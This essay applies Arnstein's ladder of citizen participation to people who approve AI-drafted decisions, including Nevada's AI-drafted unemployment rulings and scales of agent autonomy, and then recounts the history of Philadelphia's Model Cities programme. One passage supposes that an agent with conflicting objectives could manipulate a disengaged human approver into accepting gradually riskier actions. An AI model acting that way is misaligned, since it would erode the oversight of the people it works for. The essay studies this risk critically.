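# Tokenism and the ladder of citizen participation, applied to human approval of AI decisions

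## What a human approval role is

A human approval role is a position whose holder must consent before a decision that someone else has made or drafted takes effect. Such roles have long existed in government and business, where ministers sign orders that civil servants wrote and boards vote on budgets that managers prepared. Earlier software supplied a score or a search result, but AI systems can now write a complete decision, and institutions have begun to give people the role of approving these decisions. The system is the proposer, and the person who says yes or no is the approver. Whether humans remain in control depends on how much power the approver has, though officials tend to present the approver as proof that they do. Students of citizen participation have argued over a very similar question for decades. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked the ways in which public bodies involve citizens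 by how much power citizens receive, and she used the word tokenism for arrangements in which people are heard but cannot ensure that anyone heeds them.

### The referee in Nevada

When a resident of Nevada disputes a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. In March 2026 the state's employment department was weeks away from using a tool run by Google to draft these rulings, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool would review the hearing material, check the relevant state law and draft a ruling, which the referee would have to approve.

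The contract with Google requires at least 90% accuracy, as judged by state workers. At that minimum, one in ten of the drafts that reach the referee is wrong. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, told the newspaper that his staff had fixed both faults.

Formally, the referee has full authority over the decision and doesn't have to accept a draft. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a government technology award, promises that referees "retain complete decision-making authority". The entry is promotional, and it credits the tool with cutting turnaround times by up to 75%, although the department was still testing it on old appeals the following spring. But there is no particular reason to doubt its claim about the referees' formal authority.

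The claimant's position is much weaker. She can start an appeal and testify at the hearing, but the department does not need her consent to run her case through the tool. State senator Dina Neal, who had sponsored a failed bill on AI oversight, objected by asking of the contract with Google, "where does the Nevada citizen fit inside of that relationship?" The claimant can go to court after the ruling, but a district court may not replace the referee's judgment with its own, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a commentary on the Nevada plan, points out. So if the referee signs a bad draft, a judge will not decide the case from scratch.

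### What the referee's power consists of

Every approver has at least a veto, the power to stop a proposal but not to write or amend one. Directive power is the power to set goals and to write or amend proposals. Nevada's referee formally has a veto and some directive power. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI* reports that if the reviewer disagrees with a draft, the department revises the document and investigates what went wrong. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* describes the reviewer as approving or editing the decision, with feedback for the department. But her directive power is limited to individual cases, since she did not choose the tool or set the 90% floor.

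How much of this authority she can use depends partly on how much time she has. Officials told The Nevada Independent that a ruling takes between ten minutes and several hours without AI, that the tool can produce one in five minutes, and that human review can add another ten to thirty. The new process therefore takes fifteen to thirty-five minutes, which is no faster than before for the simplest appeals. The savings have to come from the complicated ones, where half an hour of checking replaces several hours of work, and those are presumably also the cases in which a missed document or a wrong statute is hardest to spot. Okemwa's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services as saying that the time savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". That is too strong as a general claim, since checking a good draft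 can be quicker than writing one. Still, a department that spends $2.6 million to save its referees' time has a reason to dislike long reviews.

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals come up, in what form and when. In Nevada the claimant has a small part of this power, because the claimant decides whether there is an appeal. The department and its tool determine the form of the proposal. A referee who used to start with a pile of evidence now starts with a complete draft ruling, with the facts selected, the statute named and a result reached. If she also held the hearing, she can check the draft against her own memory of the witnesses. A reviewer who knows the case only through the draft would have much less to check it against.

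Control over which cases are reviewed can matter even where people make every decision. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that identifies claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review. The department promises that staff will make all the decisions. Staff can clear any claimant whose file reaches them, but they have less say over which files do, and the review itself may be an ordeal even for a claimant who is cleared.

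Finally, an approval role has a fallback, which is what happens if the approver refuses. The more harm a refusal would do, the less the veto is worth. The fallback is mild for the Nevada referee. If she refuses, somebody corrects the ruling, the claimant waits a bit longer, and the department looks into the error. Refusing mostly takes up her own time. She is therefore a comparatively strong approver, at least as long as her managers treat corrections as part of the job and not as a backlog.

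### Three kinds of approver

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for roles that have little in common politically. They differ in whom the approver answers to.

The referee is an employee who reviews on behalf of an institution. She may be conscientious, and she may well protect claimants better than any elected body would. But the department, not the claimants, appoints her, sets her workload and can change her duties. When she overrules the tool, power moves from software to staff within the same department, and the public gains none.

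An individual user who confirms the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking travel or changing files) is in a different situation, because she picks the task and can usually stop using the agent if it disappoints her. Her approval protects her own interests, but it does not give a say to other people the agent's actions might harm.

Some bodies answer to the people a decision affects. Nevada has something similar in its Board of Examiners, though the board reviews the contract for the tool rather than individual cases. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* explained in 2024 that the contract had to go before the board, which is made up of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state. All three are elected, so voters who dislike what they approve can remove them.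 A refusal by the board would have had harsher consequences than one by the referee, because there was a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, by TechSpot's count, and people waiting for money would probably have gone on waiting. State officials approved the contract that August.

Only a body of this last kind might give citizens what Arnstein called citizen power, the ability to negotiate, decide or govern, and even it may not. The Board of Examiners answers to every voter in Nevada, but people with a pending unemployment appeal are a tiny part of that electorate. The board also approved the system rather than its individual rulings, so no claimant can turn to it about her own case. Approval by the referee or the individual user cannot amount to citizen power, however carefully they read what they sign. Much of the confusion about human oversight comes from treating evidence that an employee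 can refuse as evidence that the public can.

### Taking part in a decision and correcting it

Approvers also differ in when they act. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) sorts overseers by whether they have "counterfactual influence", meaning that their involvement could have changed the system's initial output. Overseers who have it help make the decision, which Laux calls first-degree oversight. His examples include doctors who weigh a diagnostic prediction and judges who consult a risk score. Overseers without this influence can only correct a decision after it is made, through reviews, audits and appeals. This is second-degree oversight, and it can have several layers. At Meta, for example, human moderators help decide which posts stay up, and the company's Oversight Board hears appeals against those decisions.

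The Nevada referee's signature is constitutive because there is no ruling without it, while the district court's role is corrective. (The appeal is also a correction of the department's earlier decision on benefits, so the referee is a second-degree overseer of that decision and a first-degree overseer of the tool's draft.) If a constitutive approver does nothing, the decision does not take effect, whereas under corrective oversight it stands unless someone, usually the person it has hurt, finds the time and knowledge to object.

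Laux applies the same test to developers. Suppose a bank's software cancels card payments above a certain probability of fraud, without a human judging each case. Whoever chose the threshold still influenced every cancellation. He therefore thinks whether developers count as first-degree overseers has to be decided case by case. In Nevada, the test would also cover the engineers who configure the tool and the officials who settled on 90%, who may influence the rulings overall more than any single referee does.

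Counterfactual influence requires only that the outcome *could* have been different. A referee who has signed a thousand drafts without changing a word still meets this definition, because she could have refused the next one. Laux is aware of this and sets aside the question of effectiveness when he draws the distinction, so it identifies a person's place in the process but not whether she does anything there.

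### The approver on scales of autonomy

Engineers place the approver on their own scale, which ranks systems by how much they do without people. The practice goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on operating underwater vehicles remotely. Later authors usually reproduce its ten levels in a condensed form, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) sets out and criticises. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then tells the human, at level 8 it tells the human only if asked, at level 9 it does so only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

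Nevada's process is at level 5. A small software change would move it to level 6 by adding a timer that releases the ruling unless the referee objects. Her silence would then count as consent instead of refusal.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a true ranking. They ask who holds more power, the one who chooses among options or the one who fetches them, if the fetcher can also filter the options and the chooser has no other way to learn what they were. This is the problem of agenda control, raised here in robotics. They also note that Sheridan and Verplank's original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step". A benefit ruling takes several steps, such as deciding which testimony to believe, which statute applies and what follows from it, and the referee's one signature has to cover them all.

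*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a more recent scale, which covers whole tasks. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability, and names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
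|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Call on the agent; approve any action it suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent together | Edit the plan and the work; take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Request changes, but not necessarily take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Say in advance which actions need approval; approve or reject them; supply passwords |
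| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity logs; switch the agent off |

The approver is the fourth of five user roles, and only the observer has less say in directing the work. Feng and colleagues follow one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who reviews the agent's plan and can have it redone. At level 4, the user is an approver, who also sees the plan, but the agent displays it only for transparency and does not wait for comments. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, whereas a level 4 agent has already settled on a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. If the user says no, the agent offers other formats, so the user is still choosing among options the agent proposed.

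Approval also occurs at level 1, where an agent must get the user's agreement before carrying out an action it suggests. But the user does the planning at this level and can tell whether the suggestion fits. In other cases, a person may click the same "approve" button without having had any other part in the work.

This explains why other scales place approval quite differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of such measures, includes a four-step scale from the OECD that rates a system that "only proceeds if the human approves" as having low autonomy, the second-lowest step. The OECD scale measures who can set an action in motion, so it gives weight to the approver's veto. Feng and colleagues' five-level scale gives more weight to who plans the work, which an approver has almost no part in, so it mostly reflects the loss of directive power. An institution that wants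 to advertise human control therefore has a reason to prefer the OECD scale.

The referee's role does not exactly match any of the five levels. She receives a finished ruling to sign, which is typical of level 4, but she also has the right to edit it, which belongs to level 2. Her actual role depends on whether she uses that right. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many lower-stakes decisions and level 1 for high-stakes work that demands expertise. This is a problem for Nevada, because a ruling on whether an unemployed person gets her benefits is hard to describe as low-stakes.

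The paper also acknowledges that the approver's role is weak. One of its open questions about level 4 is how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", since disengaged users approve with less care and may let through things they never intended. Another is how the agent can determine when to ask, because it has to decide which of its actions are consequential, and an approver cannot refuse an action she is never shown. The paper also compares an agent that can earn money entirely on its own with one that needs a simple approval to do so. It concludes that the two carry similar risks, which means the approval step in that example adds almost no protection.

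Their last worry is about agents whose objectives conflict with those of their users. Such an agent could exploit a disengaged approver by gradually persuading her to agree to riskier actions. This is one version of the wider fear that humans will slowly lose influence over AI systems without anyone deciding to give it up. Nevada state senator Skip Daly expects something similar to happen with the appeals tool, even without bad intent. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent.

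## Arnstein's ladder and where approval falls on it

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked public programmes by how much power citizens had over the result, whereas engineers' scales rank a machine by how much it leaves to its user. She took her examples from three American federal programmes. Urban renewal rebuilt run-down city districts and displaced so many Black residents that people had begun to call it "Negro removal". The anti-poverty programme supported about 1,000 local Community Action Programs under a rule requiring "maximum feasible participation". Model Cities, run by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), gave cities grants to spend a year planning the recovery of a poor neighbourhood and five more years carrying out the plan.

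Arnstein compares citizen participation to spinach, which nobody opposes in principle because it is good for you. Support weakens, she observes, when poor people ask for it, and collapses when they say that participation means redistributing power. Arnstein defines it the same way, as "the redistribution of power that enables the have-not citizens" to enter political and economic processes that currently exclude them. It lets them help determine how officials share information, set goals, spend taxes, run programmes and hand out contracts. Nearly everything on this list is directive power or agenda control, and the list does not include approving or rejecting a finished proposal.

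Arnstein was the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities from 1967 to 1968, according to Gaber's *Building "A Ladder of Citizen Participation"* (2019). In March 1967 she circulated a staff paper called "Rhetoric and Reality", which already had eight levels: inform, consult, joint planning, negotiate, decide, delegate, advocate planning and neighbourhood control. None of these names describes sham participation. Manipulation, therapy and placation appear only in the published version, which Arnstein wrote after leaving the department and described as "designed to be provocative".

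### The eight rungs

| Rung | Arnstein's group | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials, who use a citizens' committee to advertise their plan |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials, who treat the participants as the problem |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials, who tell people what they intend |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials, who ask for opinions and may ignore them |
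| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Officials, who let some citizens advise them from inside |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens and officials, by negotiation |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens, who dominate decisions on a particular plan or programme |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens, who govern the programme and negotiate any outside changes |

Under urban renewal, city housing officials invited socially prominent people onto citizen advisory committees, with subcommittees that were supposed to protect minorities. Arnstein writes that these bodies "functioned mostly as letterheads". At their meetings the officials advised the citizens, and federal guidelines openly listed public relations among the committees' functions. Her main example of therapy involves a father in Pennsylvania who took his sick baby to a hospital clinic, where a young doctor told him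 to go home and feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the board of the local Community Action Agency, the board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital. Arnstein thought therapy might deserve the lowest rung because it is both dishonest and arrogant.

Informing usually means pamphlets, posters and press notices, often so late in the planning that nobody can change much. Consultation adds surveys and hearings. In surveys paid for with anti-poverty money, poor housewives kept saying they wanted "tot-lots", or small playgrounds. Most of the women did not know what else they could have had, and Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if anyone had mentioned free health insurance. So the people who wrote the questionnaire had largely determined the answer. Consultation sometimes works,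 though. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners listened, although nothing obliged them to, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead.

Placation puts a few citizens inside the institution. Officials might choose some "worthy" poor people for a school board or police commission, where the established members can outvote them. Model Cities advisory committees could plan as much as they liked, but officials kept the right to judge whether their advice was legitimate or feasible.

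Arnstein's example of partnership is Philadelphia, where the city had written a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages and wanted community leaders to endorse it. The leaders refused, won a couple of weeks to review it, and wrote a new section on citizen participation, which the city sent to Washington word for word. An example of delegated power is New Haven, where residents of the Hill neighbourhood set up a corporation that prepared the entire Model Cities plan. The corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed the plan. Arnstein had to look outside Model Cities for examples of citizen control, such as a farmers' marketing cooperative in Alabama. Its elected board had two poor Black farmers from each of ten counties, and it kept going although local opponents used force to stop its trucks.

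### Approval on five different rungs

Approval appears at the bottom, in the middle and near the top of Arnstein's ladder, but has no rung of its own. The people giving it often do much the same thing at each level.

Arnstein's account of manipulation includes neighbourhood councils that Community Action Agencies set up to "prove" that ordinary people were involved. An agency asks the members to sign a proposal for a centre that will bring doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists under one roof. They sign, and proudly tell their neighbours. After the opening they find that the centre, which costs $2 million a year, only refers people to the same agencies across town, which now turn away anyone without a referral slip. The members had no advisers of their own to explain the fine print. Arnstein does not name the city and calls the episode "almost typical", so it may be a composite.

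In Providence, Rhode Island, the approvers were elected residents, almost all of whom attended three to five meetings a week. They spent an hour discussing where to put six tot-lots in a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white. When several Black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white district and two in the Black one, a city official gave a long technical answer about land costs that most of the residents did not understand. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer distribution, but nobody proposed one, and the residents endorsed the plan. Arnstein classes this as informing. The residents were elected and conscientious, but this did them little good because the official was their only source of information about the alternatives.

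Before the Hill residents of New Haven won control of their planning money, they attended a meeting that Arnstein calls a classic misuse of consultation. Members of a parents' association demanded to know why no residents had helped to write the city's grant proposal. The director of the local agency told the 300 people present that the meeting was itself an example of participation in planning. To prove it, he asked for a show of hands on each component of the proposal, such as a health clinic. An observer said it was like asking "who favors motherhood". The director did not hold a vote on who should write the proposal, which was what the residents were angry about.

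The Model Cities policy boards come closest to the case of a person signing a machine's draft. In February 1969 a private firm, the Organization for Social and Technical Innovation, reported on the programme in the north-eastern states. It found that agency staff made most of the major planning decisions and that the boards then approved them "in a formalistic way". Although the boards had a formal approval role, Arnstein places the great majority of Model Cities programmes, including their boards, at placation or below.

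Approval also occurs at rung 7. In one of Arnstein's models of delegated power, citizens and officials meet in separate, parallel groups, and citizens have a veto if negotiation cannot settle a dispute. She thought this suited neighbourhoods too embittered to sit on a joint board with city hall. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further with an ordinance that created a board of sixteen elected residents and eight appointees from public and private agencies. The board could hire and fire staff, set policy and approve all plans, and a majority of the neighbourhood's residents then had to approve each plan in a referendum. Cambridge residents voted for or against a proposal, as people did in New Haven's meeting hall, but they had elected most of the board that controlled the staff who wrote it.

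Even so, no Model City reached rung 8. Federal law gave each elected city council a final veto over its city's plan, and HUD would not fund a plan without the council's approval. In Richmond, California, the council agreed to give citizens a "counter-veto", but Arnstein reports that the details were ambiguous and untested. It's hard to see how it could have forced a plan through. If the council and the residents blocked each other, there would presumably have been no plan and no federal money, which would have hurt the neighbourhood more than the council.

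Citizens had elected the council, but that did not necessarily amount to citizen control. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a critic of the anti-poverty programme, argued that councils represented the community. Arnstein answers with the lawyer Adam Walinsky's description of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York with 450,000 residents. It had one high school, received no urban renewal money for fifteen years, and needed a lawsuit to get its first congressman in 1968. Its residents could vote, but the rest of the city easily outnumbered them. People with unemployment appeals are likewise a minority of the voters who elect Nevada's Board of Examiners.

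### What puts an approver on a higher rung

If approval occurs on so many rungs, announcing an approval step does not show how much power an institution has shared. The number of seats does not show this either. The Philadelphia residents held only five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and Arnstein says elsewhere that officials can easily outvote such a minority. She still counts the arrangement as a partnership because the residents also had a federation of neighbourhood groups behind them, more than $20,000 a month for organisers and planners, and a veto over what went to the council.

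Arnstein lists the conditions under which partnership works best. The community has an organised power base, and the citizen leaders are accountable to it. The group can pay those leaders for their time, and can hire and fire its own technicians, lawyers and organisers, so that its experts do not depend on city hall. Once the two sides have negotiated the ground rules, neither can change them alone.

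Timing belongs with these, although Arnstein does not list it with them. Citizens who learn of a plan late can do little about it, and the Philadelphia leaders needed their extra weeks before they could write anything. According to the consultants' report on the north-eastern cities, some residents there were directly responsible for writing plans, but they had so little time and independent technical help that they could only produce "very traditional approaches". Without resources, the power to direct a plan can therefore give residents almost as little influence as a veto does.

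Arnstein says that how far people are placated depends largely on the quality of the technical help they have in stating their priorities and on how well the community has organised to press for them. A well-advised group may understand what is wrong with a plan but be unable to stop it because it has no organisation. An organised group can stop a plan, but without advisers it may not know which one to stop. The Providence residents lacked technical help, however well organised they were.

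These conditions carry over to AI fairly directly. Nevada's referee works under ground rules that her department can change on its own. For a citizens' panel asked to approve a benefits tool, the lack of independent experts would probably matter most. The panel would have to ask the vendor or the agency how the tool behaves, which would put it in roughly the same position as the Providence residents who asked about land costs.

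Arnstein estimates that only about 15 of the 75 cities in the first round of Model Cities had reached a significant degree of power-sharing. She names eight cities where residents had the dominant role, so if the 15 include those eight, about seven were partnerships. In all but one of the 15, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate by threatening to oppose its grant and sending delegations to Washington. The exception was Cambridge, where city hall offered to share power and HUD let it spend several months of planning money on helping residents to organise first.

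Arnstein was well placed to judge, but she does not explain how she arrived at the count. She supports her wider criticisms with a December 1968 HUD bulletin, which found that most local agencies never negotiated the terms of participation with residents. Many participants did not know that they could refuse help from city technicians they distrusted, and some had not received HUD's own materials. The bulletin also noted that participants came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent to a city plan probably did not reflect the views of the unemployed or the very poor.

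This is good evidence about how people came to approve plans they had not shaped, but it isn't independent. According to the American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a summary of Gaber's research, Arnstein and her colleagues produced that bulletin themselves, from observation and interviews with programme directors. Gaber identifies it as the source of the ladder. When Arnstein writes that the bulletin "attests to" her criticisms, she is citing her own earlier work. The consultants' report is a better check, although the firm was contracted to help citizens in the programme and may have shared their frustration.

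Gaber's research also changes how one reads Arnstein's claim that citizens usually take power rather than receive it from cities. Gaber finds that the article covers only half of her work on participation at HUD. The other half concerned local governments that took the lead and built long-term partnerships with community groups. The same bulletin contained a "checklist for action", which proposed a coalition of government and neighbourhood representatives to mediate between the two sides and find common ground. Planners remember the ladder better, but an official who wanted to share power would learn more from the checklist.

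### What Arnstein conceded

Arnstein acknowledges that the ladder is a simplification and that the real world might need 150 rungs with blurrier boundaries. She also concedes that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. She keeps the two categories because each side tends to see the other as one, but that does not make the categories accurate. For example, a resident who chairs a neighbourhood board may be powerless before city hall but quite powerful over her neighbours.

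The same practice can also belong on different rungs. A city may hire poor residents to use their skills, to placate them or to co-opt them, and Arnstein reports that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to silence and discredit them. An observer who sees only the appointment cannot tell why the city made it. This supports the view that the rung of human approval also depends on its circumstances.

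Arnstein leaves the main obstacles to participation out of her typology. Among the powerful, these include racism, paternalism and reluctance to give anything up. Poor communities lack political infrastructure and knowledge, and struggle to organise a representative group when so many people distrust the process. The ladder therefore describes positions without explaining how people move between them. Participatory Methods' *Levels of participation* makes this criticism too, and notes that people may move up and down within the same programme. New Haven's residents went from a staged vote to control of a planning budget within about two years.

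Arnstein also lists arguments against community control, the top rung: that it encourages separatism, splits up public services, costs more, conflicts with merit-based hiring, lets local opportunists replace the old ones, and can leave citizens in charge of a programme with too little money to succeed. She says that people should not take these arguments lightly, but counters with embittered residents' claim that everything else had failed. That claim is a reason to try community control, but it doesn't show that the objections are wrong.

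### Whether higher is better

Many critics object to the idea that participants should always want to climb. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, calls the ladder a "useful corrective" to naive enthusiasm but "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool, partly because Arnstein merges a measure of influence with a judgement of worth. He argues that in some settings the public should have a consultative role rather than full control.

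Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, examined Arnstein's model against experience in health care in Britain, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Canada. They argue that for some patients taking part is a goal in itself, and that focusing only on power overlooks the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring. Some users do not want to be involved at all, and others want different roles at different times. They would replace the ladder with a mosaic, in which many different tiles form a picture.

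They are right about what people want, but a patient who is happy to advise is still only advising. The arrangement may suit her, but that doesn't mean she has any power over the result. Arnstein calls informing and consulting legitimate steps, and objects when officials offer nothing more. She didn't ignore lay knowledge either. In her Denver example, the planners changed their minds because residents knew something they did not. The criticism applies better to people who use the ladder to grade programs and count every consultation as a failure. Many of Nevada's claimants, for instance, would probably rather have a careful referee than a seat on a committee.

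However, what people say they want is not always a reliable guide. The housewives who asked for playgrounds were choosing from what they thought they could get. White (1996), in *Depoliticising development*, a study of aid projects, argues that people who do not voice an interest may have no confidence that they can achieve it. If a survey found that citizens were content to leave AI approvals to an agency, researchers would need to check whether the respondents doubted they could get a larger role.

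### When nobody agrees on the problem

Arnstein's examples mostly involve a known problem and a dispute over who decides. Collins and Ison (2006), in *Dare we jump off Arnstein's ladder?*, argue that this focus misses many of the hardest cases. Their evidence comes from European research on water catchments, the areas of land that drain into a river. Farming, flood risk, wildlife and building affect one another there, and the people involved disagree about what the problem is. They point out that a ladder is useful only in relation to something it leans against, and that Arnstein offers no way to analyse that context. Roles are also less fixed than she assumes, because people's responsibilities may emerge only as they work on the issue together.

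Their alternative is social learning, in which the parties build a shared understanding of the situation and change their behaviour as a result. They treat it as a complement to regulation and other conventional policies, which still suit problems that everyone defines in the same way.

This is a serious difficulty for approval as a form of participation, perhaps more so than for the ladder. By the time a draft reaches an approver, someone has already decided what the question is, and for a contested problem that decision matters most. The referee can reject a ruling that cites the wrong statute, but her task gives her no occasion to ask whether slow drafting causes Nevada's backlog.

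Social learning still involves power. Someone has to choose the participants, pay the facilitator and decide when to end the discussion. Collins and Ison say that the process needs "proper facilitation, institutional support and a conducive policy environment", all of which powerful institutions can withhold. They also assume that stakeholders will act in the collective interest if they have the chance to learn. The New Haven officials Arnstein describes could have called their meeting a learning process as easily as they called it participation, and her question about who decides would still apply.

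### Why each side takes part

White opens with a group of Bangladeshi NGO leaders deciding whether to attend an official meeting about a plan they dislike. If they stay away, they lose their grounds for complaint. If they go, past experience suggests that the plan will not change, but they will still be listed among the experts whose opinions it supposedly reflects. White uses the story to ask what each side wants from participation, which a person's rung on a ladder does not show.

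She distinguishes four forms of participation. In nominal participation, the people in charge want legitimacy, the participants want to be included, and the result is display. Her example is a network of Zambian women's groups that let government departments claim popular support, while many members stayed on the membership lists in case a loan became available. Instrumental participation serves efficiency, as when African villagers supply the labour for a school because government funding is no longer available. In representative participation, the participants want leverage and the people running the programme want it to last. Transformative participation aims at empowerment for its own sake.

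The forms can change over time. In the Philippines, 25 families set up a cooperative store and learned to run it by discussion and consensus. When officials told them to vote for President Marcos and would not answer questions, the villagers decided on their own to boycott the election, and all 398 of them spoiled their ballots. White concludes that "exit may be the most empowering option" where the terms of participation are bad. Arnstein's ladder leaves out exit because it ranks people by what they can do inside a process that officials designed. An approver who resigns, or a citizens' panel that refuses to endorse a system, may have more effect than one that stays and votes no.

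White's cases are illustrations, and she warns that real projects mix several interests. The four forms work best as a supplement to Arnstein's rungs. The ladder can show that a panel only advises, and White's questions help explain why an agency wanted it and why its members keep attending. She also suggests being suspicious when a supposedly participatory programme produces no conflict, since a real shift in power usually upsets somebody.

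The American Planning Association's *Revisiting Arnstein's Ladder* summarises a proposal by Gwendolyn Blue, Marit Rosol and Victoria Fast to widen the standard of justice behind the ladder, considering recognition and participation alongside redistribution. Recognition here means cultural justice, which a group could still lack after winning its share of seats and money.

### Three questions in place of one ladder

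Fung's revision is the most useful for approval roles because it separates three questions that a single ladder combines. The axes of his democracy cube are who takes part, how they communicate and decide, and how their conclusions bind public authority. Participants range from anyone who turns up, through randomly chosen citizens and unpaid neighbourhood representatives, to elected politicians and expert administrators. They may only listen, or they may state their preferences, develop them, bargain, deliberate or apply technical expertise. Taking part may only educate them, or it may let them influence public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them or decide directly.

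| What people approved | Who took part | How they decided | What it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a grant proposal, New Haven | About 300 residents at a meeting | A show of hands on items that officials chose | Apparently nothing |
| A playground plan, Providence | Elected residents | They heard an official's explanation and endorsed it | Unclear; Arnstein does not say what a refusal would have done |
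| Model Cities plans, Cambridge | A board with a majority of elected residents, then the neighbourhood | Review by the board, then a referendum | The city's programme, subject to the council's final approval |
| A draft benefit ruling, Nevada | One state employee | Her own expertise, applied to a draft | One claimant's case |

The Providence residents do well on the first question, since voters had chosen them, but badly on the second. The Nevada referee has expertise and direct authority, but nobody affected by the ruling chose her. In Fung's cube, she belongs with the typical public agency, where trained experts make decisions that they have the authority to carry out. Fung places that agency at nearly the opposite corner from the public hearing. More training or time would make the referee a better expert, but the people affected by the ruling still would not have chosen her.

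Fung's five levels of authority don't include a veto on its own. A body that can stop a plan but not write one falls somewhere between his third level, advising, and his fourth, governing jointly. Arnstein puts a citizen veto as high as rung 7, but the veto she describes belongs to a separate citizens' group that negotiates with officials and uses it only when talks fail. A veto without the negotiations would presumably rank lower.

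Fung also argues that how much power participants need depends on what participation is for. If officials have merely lost touch with public opinion, a well-run discussion among representative citizens can help them without having any formal power. But where injustice comes from political inequality, he finds that the people who benefit from the existing arrangement typically ignore advice, and that a participatory body can replace unjust decision-makers only if it has direct authority. His example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where a left-wing city government moved decisions about capital spending from the council to open neighbourhood assemblies. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%, and sewer coverage from 45% to 98%. The governing party had promised to shift spending towards the poor, so these gains cannot all be credited to the assemblies. Fung is Arnstein's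 best-known critic, but his position is close to hers on the kind of case she cared about most.

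## What happened to citizen vetoes and consultations

When Arnstein published her ladder in July 1969, with Philadelphia as her example of a working partnership, that partnership had already collapsed. The city's contract with the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council (AWC), had expired on 30 June, after federal and city officials cut back the AWC's role without consulting it. In Arnstein's idea of partnership, neither side could change the agreed terms alone. That condition held in Philadelphia for less than two years.

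The AWC sued, and the case reached a federal appeals court three times. The judges disagreed about who was to blame, so their opinions include both the city's account and the residents'.

### A veto that depended on a contract

In early 1967, Philadelphia rushed to meet a deadline to apply for Model Cities money and consulted none of the quarter of a million people in the target area, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities*. Federal guidelines called for citizen participation, so Mayor James Tate needed a community partner quickly. When local activists demanded an equal place in the planning, he agreed. In April, about 500 neighbourhood representatives voted to create the AWC, and William Meek, an educator and social worker, became its director.

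Besides the five seats, monthly budget and veto that Arnstein counted as partnership, the AWC had the right to initiate plans. Under the veto, the city's Model Cities agency could not send a plan to the elected city council until it had settled any differences with the AWC. Arnstein reports that the AWC thought its following was strong enough to overcome last-minute objections from the council, even to bold ideas such as an experimental income scheme for 900 poor families.

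The plan the two sides agreed on would have given the AWC even more power. Seven new non-profit corporations would have run much of the programme, and the AWC would have chosen a majority of the directors at four of them and a large minority at the other three.

Officials at HUD, the federal housing department, objected that the AWC would have a conflict of interest if it operated the programme it was supposed to plan and evaluate. In March 1969 Assistant Secretary Floyd Hyde wrote to the mayors of the Model Cities that citizen groups were not meant to run programmes. In April another HUD official recorded that Meek had agreed not to propose "extensive program operation" by the AWC. Twelve days later the city submitted a revised application, written with the AWC, that still included the seven corporations.

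HUD had a point, because a group that controls the people doing the work is partly evaluating itself. Even Judge Biggs, who later ruled for the AWC in *North City Area-wide Council, Inc. v. George W. Romney* (1972), accepted that there was a conflict. He objected to how the officials dealt with it.

On 27 May Hyde wrote to the mayor that the AWC was too heavily involved and the city not involved enough. On 2 June Hyde's deputy, Robert Baida, met Goldie Watson, the city's Model Cities administrator, without anyone from the AWC, and gave her ten days to submit a proper plan. Biggs found no adequate reason for such a short deadline. HUD's own standards required that residents have enough information and time to make proposals and "react knowledgeably" to those of others. Watson protested against the new policy but gave in. Biggs did not blame her character for this, remarking that whoever provides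 the money makes the decisions.

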